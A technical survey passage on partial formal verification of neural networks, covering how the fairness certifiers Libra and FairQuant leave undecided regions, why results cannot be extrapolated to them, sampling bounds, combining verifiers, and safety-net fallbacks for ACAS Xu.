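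The most direct proof runs the network on every possible input. For sequences of K = 4 numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. This proof is pay-as-you-go because a partial run already gives a lower bound on accuracy. If the network is right on every sequence in the first quarter, its accuracy is at least 25%, and checking the next quarter can raise that bound.

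A shorter proof relies on understanding how the network works. For example, if the network finds the largest number by giving it the most attention, a proof can compare attention for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers. The proof then needs a worst-case bound on everything the explanation leaves out. Each unexplained part of the weights may be small and patternless, but the bound has to cover the case where they all push towards the wrong answer at once. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these errors as the main obstacle to short proofs. Interval arithmetic loses precision for a similar reason, since it also combines extremes that cannot occur together.

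With more compute, the user can choose a longer proof that assumes less and gives a tighter bound. This means starting a new proof, because the shorter one has no unfinished part to continue. The bounds from separate proofs also cannot be added the way coverage can. Two disjoint certified regions that each cover 40% of the inputs cover 80% together, but a proof of 40% accuracy and another of 60% accuracy for the same network only establish 60%. The proofs resemble contract algorithms in that the user has to choose one to fit the budget.

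The explanation does carry over from one proof to the next. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the network better makes proofs shorter, and that the tightness of the bound measures how faithful the explanation is. So far this applies to single-layer transformers without the ReLU layers that make the other networks here hard to verify.

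## What a partial certificate says about the part left out

A partial certificate settles whether a property holds for the inputs it covers and leaves the rest open. Its results can't be extrapolated to the rest the way a poll of a random sample is extrapolated to a population, because certifiers finish the regions that take little computation instead of sampling at random.

### Easy and hard regions differ

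In Libra's credit example, the first round covered loan amounts up to 0.75 and found bias in 21.5% of the input space, which is 28.6% of the part it had analysed. The second round found bias in about 97% of the excluded quarter, which brought the total to 45.76% of the input space. Extrapolating from the first round would have given 28.6%.

Biased regions tend to be harder to analyze because a region that contains a violation must contain inputs from both output classes. Libra's forward pre-analysis can only certify regions with a single class, so every violation lies in a region that needs the backward analysis, which takes more computation. When Libra covered 35% of the input space of the 40-neuron Adult network, 767 of the 768 completed regions had a single class, so it was bound to find almost no bias there, however much the other 65% contains.

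From a certain depth on, FairQuant abandons a region as soon as random sampling finds an unfair pair in it, so every region abandoned this way contains a known violation. On the network AC1, it certified 91% of the input space and falsified none. Extrapolating from those figures to the undecided part would give no unfairness, but FairQuant had found 6,151 unfair pairs.

Extrapolating from the analysed part can also overestimate bias. On the small test network in Libra's repository, analysis with the interval domain excluded three thin slices, 4.7% of the input space, because the interval bounds were too loose there. About 75% of the analysed part was biased, but analysis with a more precise domain later found bias in only about a third of the excluded slices. A user therefore can't correct an extrapolation by always adjusting it upwards.

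What does hold is a pair of bounds. If b is the biased share found so far and u is the undecided share, then

b ≤ true biased share ≤ b + u.

After the first round of the credit example, the bounds are 21.5% and 46.5%, and the true figure is close to the upper one. The extrapolated figure always lies between the bounds, so you can't detect an error by comparing it with them. Here it was off by 17.2 percentage points, out of a possible 17.9. Urban and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about the excluded quarter.

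### Why the last part can take the most computation

FairQuant and PV can decide a box of inputs only if each group's inputs in it lie entirely on one side of the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. With d input variables, halving the undecided share therefore takes about 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many boxes, which is why PV's bounds tightened so slowly on the ACAS Xu networks.

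With two inputs, each round of halving multiplies the number of boxes on the boundary by 2. If the boundary is the diagonal of a square, the first cuts produce four boxes, two of which are on the diagonal. Cutting these two again gives eight boxes, four of them on the diagonal. With six inputs, the factor is 32, because halving a box along every input gives 64 boxes and about half of them still touch the boundary. The figures in the table count only the boxes on the boundary and are based on an assumed speed of a thousand boxes analysed per second.

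| Undecided share | Boxes, two inputs | Boxes, six inputs | Time, six inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 32 | 0.03 s |
| 12.5% | 8 | 32,768 | 33 s |
| 3.1% | 32 | 34 million | 9 h |
| 0.8% | 128 | 34 billion | 1.1 years |

With six inputs, reducing the undecided share from 50% to 12.5% takes half a minute, and reducing it from 3.1% to 0.8% takes about a year. Doubling the budget halves the undecided share with two inputs but reduces it by only 13% with six.

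The estimate assumes a smooth boundary that slopes with respect to every input. If the answer hardly depends on some of the inputs, a tool that chooses its cuts well can avoid cutting them, which makes d effectively smaller. Inputs with few possible values also help, because a yes-or-no input can be cut only once. Loose output bounds hurt, because they leave boxes undecided that the boundary doesn't touch.

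A large undecided share is not evidence of unfairness, because even a perfectly fair network has a decision boundary, and FairQuant leaves the boxes along it undecided.

### Exact analysis inside a region

Libra can settle a region that the decision boundary crosses, without fitting boxes to the boundary. In the credit example, the oldest applicants are refused above c = 0.5354, which lies in the region from 0.5 to 0.75. One backward analysis with at most four polyhedra per class found that point and settled the whole region. A tool that can only accept unmixed regions would have to keep halving the slice around 0.5354 and would never finish.

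The exact analysis can do this because the boundary of a ReLU network bends only where a neuron switches on or off. The boundary is flat within each activation pattern, so polyhedra can describe both sides exactly.

Libra pays for this in activation patterns, although fewer usually occur than the 2ᵏ conceivable ones for k undetermined neurons. With a single hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat surface, and n such surfaces divide a space with d inputs into at most

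C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For 40 neurons, that is 821 pieces with two inputs and about 4.6 million with six, compared with 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, conceivable patterns. Later layers can add many more. The number is always finite, though, so an exact analysis can in principle finish where the box-only method can only get closer.

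The last regions are often the most expensive for Libra too, but because they have the most undetermined neurons.

### What the percentage measures

By default, both tools measure volume, which treats every combination of inputs as equally common, but both methods can use a different distribution. The choice matters a great deal, so the next table recalculates the first round of the credit example for three populations. The share of applicants who ask for less than m is 1 − (1 − m)² if small loans are popular and m² if large loans are popular.

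| Loan amounts | Coverage | Bounds on the biased share | True biased share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 75% | 21.5% to 46.5% | 45.8% |
| Small loans popular | 93.8% | 15.3% to 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Large loans popular | 56.3% | 27.6% to 71.3% | 70.0% |

Every row uses the same network and certificate. A lender with mostly small loans would learn that at most about a fifth of its applications are affected, while one with mostly large loans could not rule out that as many as 71% are.

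Since the verdicts don't depend on the distribution, a user can reweight the regions after the run if the tool has kept them. Libra prints the regions, but FairQuant reports only totals, so a user can't convert its percentages to another population without rerunning it.

Uniform volume represents real data poorly. Kim and colleagues count more than 435 trillion possible individuals in the German Credit input space, but the dataset has 1,000 people, so nearly all of the volume is far from any known applicant. Modelling the distribution of each input separately would not be enough either, because inputs such as age and income are related. A simple check is to take applicants who were not used to choose the regions and count how many fall into certified ones. With 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points.

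Some of the input space describes people who cannot exist. Suppose a network takes a person's age, from 18 to 68, and their years in work, from 0 to 50. If nobody starts work before 18, half of all combinations are impossible. A certificate for 50% of the space might then cover only impossible combinations, and a reported violation might involve a 20-year-old with 40 years of experience.

Libra rules out one kind of impossible input. Networks often represent a category such as marital status with several values, one per option, where exactly one must be 1 and the others 0. Mazzucato and Urban describe a component that enforces this, so Libra's analysis excludes anyone who is both married and single. It doesn't exclude people with more years of experience than their age allows unless the user adds that condition.

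Libra also wraps boxes around biased areas, which can overstate their size. With more than one non-sensitive input, the boundary may slope, and the biased area may be only a corner of its box. Such a corner fills half the box in two dimensions, a sixth in three and 1/120 in five. The measured b is therefore not a safe lower bound in such cases, though b + u is still a safe upper bound.

Mazzucato and Urban mention more precise ways to measure the areas, but these take more computation. Drawing random points in each box and counting how many fall in the biased polyhedra would take less, but would introduce a sampling error. FairQuant does not need to measure polyhedra because it counts only whole boxes in which every pair has the same verdict.

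### Sampling the remainder

A user who can't afford to analyse the remaining regions can test random inputs from them. If a share p of the remainder violates the property, the probability that n independent draws all miss the violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≤ 3/n

with 95% confidence. After 3,000 draws without a violation, at most about 0.1% of the remainder violates the property. If the remainder is a quarter of the input space and the analysed part is certified, at most 0.025% of the whole space is in violation. The same 3,000 draws from the whole space, with no certificate, would give a bound of 0.1%. The smaller the remainder, the more each draw is worth.

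Sampling also helps when there are violations. In the credit example, each draw is a loan amount in the excluded quarter, and it counts as biased if the oldest and youngest applicants get different decisions. A hundred draws take almost no computing time, and about 97 of them would be biased. That result gives a standard 95% interval of 91.5% to 99.4% for the biased share of the quarter. Adding the 21.5% from the first round gives a range of 44.3% to 46.3% for the total, much narrower than the proved range of 21.5% to 46.5%.

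These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The draws are independent and follow the distribution that the user cares about, restricted to the remainder.
- The user fixes the remainder and the number of draws beforehand, and doesn't stop when the result looks good.
- The test detects every violation at the drawn point. For a sensitive input with two values, this takes two runs of the network. For a continuous one such as age, checking a few ages might miss a violation in between.

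FairQuant's own samples don't qualify, since it used them to decide which regions to abandon. The user would need to draw new samples from the abandoned regions, choosing each region with probability proportional to its size. FairQuant would first have to save a list of those regions. Without the list, the user could sample from the whole space and discard inputs in settled regions, but if the remainder is 1% of the space, only about one draw in a hundred would be useful.

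Sampling can never show that there are no violations. A bound of 0.1% on a quarter of the German Credit space would still allow up to about 109 billion possible individuals to be treated unfairly, and an attacker looking for bad inputs won't draw them at random. Sampling is therefore not enough for a property that must never fail, such as a rule that keeps aircraft apart. This limitation matters less for fairness if the question is how many applicants are affected. Sampling the rest of the space doesn't weaken the proof for the certified part, so the user can report a proved result for that part and a statistical one for the rest, as long as the two are kept separate.

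### Passing the remainder to another verifier

A region that one verifier cannot certify may be easy for another. Researchers developed this idea for ordinary computer programs before Libra existed. In software model checking, a tool explores the states a program can reach and tries to prove that none of them breaks a rule. Conventional tools often run out of time or memory and report nothing. *Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) has the tool output a condition instead, a formula describing the part of the program it has verified. Another tool, or the same one with different settings, then checks only the rest of the program.

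One example is a short program with two branches. The first counts to a million in a loop and checks that the counter has reached a million. The second multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the result is at least 5. An analysis based on logical formulas handles the loop easily but can't deal with multiplication. An analysis that tracks actual values computes 30 at once but would have to go through the loop a million times. Neither analysis can verify the program alone. If the first analysis passes on a condition showing that only the multiplication branch is left to verify, the second finishes the proof.

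Beyer and colleagues measured how much the condition contributes, using 24 programs and a 15-minute limit per run. The value-tracking analysis settled none and the formula-based one settled three. Running one after the other, without passing anything on, still settled only three. When the value-tracking analysis passed its condition to the formula-based one, the pair settled 22 in about a fifth of the total time.

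Switching to a second analysis early can also settle more programs in less time. On another 44 programs, the value-tracking analysis settled 35 in a total of 230 seconds when limited to about 10 seconds per program. With a limit of 15 minutes per program, it took 3,300 seconds and settled only two more. Stopping it after 10 seconds and running the formula-based analysis on whatever was still unsettled solved all 44 in 790 seconds.

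For a neural network, the condition would be a list of finished boxes. FairQuant and Libra look like a promising combination, because Libra can settle the mixed regions that FairQuant can't. FairQuant's abandoned boxes are tiny, so most neurons should be fixed in them. Neither tool cuts along the sensitive input, so both members of every pair would reach Libra in the same box.

The remainder may be hard for every tool. Even the combination failed on two of the 24 programs. The first tool may also leave the remainder in an awkward form. FairQuant left 71,012 regions undecided on AC5. Analysing them would take between 30 and 53 hours at the 1.5 to 2.7 seconds per region that Libra needed on the Japanese credit network with U = 4. Merging neighbouring regions could reduce this time. If the second tool fails, only the time spent running it is lost, since the first tool's results remain valid.

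A subtler danger is that the tools may rely on different assumptions. For example, Libra's proofs hold for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Mazzucato and Urban ignore ties between the two output scores, while Kim and colleagues treat an output of exactly zero as a refusal. Anyone who issues a combined certificate without mentioning these differences would be claiming more than either tool has proved.

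Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012), in *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*, addressed this problem for ordinary programs. (Christakis and Wüstholz later helped to develop Libra.) In their method, each tool marks every property as fully verified, verified under listed assumptions, or not verified. If one tool has proved property P under assumptions A₁ and A₂, the next tool only has to prove

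(A₁ and A₂) or P.

The remaining task is to show that either the assumptions are true or the property holds anyway. Each tool usually makes this task easier, and automatic tests can cover whatever is left at the end.

The demonstration uses a function that should always return a negative number. It takes two stored numbers, changes the sign of one if both have the same sign, and multiplies them. A checker reported no errors, but its analysis relied on the unstated assumptions that the numbers are never too large for the computer's format and that the two inputs are separate objects. Both assumptions can fail. A test generator working alone found the error that occurs when both inputs are the same object, but missed the one caused by large numbers. It found both errors once the assumptions were written into the program.

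The method also reduces testing. After two hours trying to verify a program of about 270 lines, Christakis and colleagues needed 58% to 66% fewer tests than without the verification results. A follow-up, *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*, steers the test generator towards program runs that no tool has verified.

For a network, an assumption about rounding would be natural to record. In a region where one score exceeds the other by at least m, rounding can't change the decision if it shifts each score by less than m/2. A second tool could confirm this quickly for regions with a single class. In the mixed regions that Libra certifies exactly, the scores are equal at the boundary between classes, so there is no margin and rounding might still cause unequal treatment of a few pairs.

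Christakis and colleagues acknowledge that recording assumptions doesn't protect against bugs in a verifier, and each additional tool may have bugs of its own. Testing random inputs from the certified regions would catch the more obvious errors. Tools also need a common way to exchange results. Lemberger (2024) pursues this for software through standardised formats in *Cooperative Approaches Across Test Generation and Formal Software Verification*. For Libra and FairQuant, a file of boxes, verdicts and assumptions would be a start.

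### Using the network only where it is certified

An operator can avoid using the network on the remainder instead of analyzing it further. A program checks whether each input is in a certified region. If it is, the program runs the network, and otherwise it sends the input to a fallback, such as a loan officer or a simpler rule. The check is fast because the regions come from successive cuts. The program can store the cuts as a tree and find the right region with one comparison per cut, at most 20 in FairQuant.

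In the credit example, the network would decide on amounts up to 0.535 and a loan officer on the rest. The officer's share of applications equals the upper bound on bias in the table above: 46.5% if all amounts are equally common, 21.6% if small loans are popular and 71.3% if large ones are. More computation would hardly reduce this share, because analysing the excluded quarter certifies only another 0.7% of the space and nearly everything else there is biased.

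The check doesn't depend on age, because every region contains all ages. Two applicants who differ only in age therefore always go to the same decision-maker. A loan officer may be biased too, but if the fallback ignores age, the combined system satisfies dependency fairness everywhere, even though the network doesn't. The check may still disadvantage everyone who asks for a large loan, for instance through longer waiting times, but it does so regardless of age.

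Aviation researchers have developed a similar design for ACAS Xu. The original collision-avoidance system looks up the right advice for each situation in very large tables, which neural networks can replace to save memory. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores a hybrid design that keeps the system safe and certifiable. In the version known as a safety net, a verifier checks box by box whether the network agrees with the table. The system stores the table's entries for any box where the verifier can't confirm agreement. During flight, it consults the stored entries first and uses the network only if there are none. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that this simplifies certification because the table is the specification, so a system that always agrees with the table meets the specification by definition.

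The remainder is probably not a random sample here either. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) tested five of the networks and found that they did much worse in situations that call for an avoidance manoeuvre than when the aircraft can carry on. A network can thus have a high average accuracy and still fail mainly where mistakes are most dangerous, which is also where a safety net would be needed most often.

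A safety net saves memory only if most boxes need no stored entries. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that in an earlier horizontal-only version, the network took up more memory than the stored entries. It also studies how the network's design affects the total size. The approach is harder to apply to tasks without a trusted table, where the fallback may be slow, expensive or no safer than the network.

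A partial certificate can still support a proof about a larger system without a fallback. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports 177 regions of inputs to an ACAS Xu network with proved guarantees. The network never gives wrong advice in 125 of them, and never gives particular kinds of wrong advice in the other 52. A model checker can use these guarantees when it analyses the whole aircraft system. For inputs outside the regions, it would have to allow for any advice, so the proof succeeds only if the rest of the system stays safe regardless.
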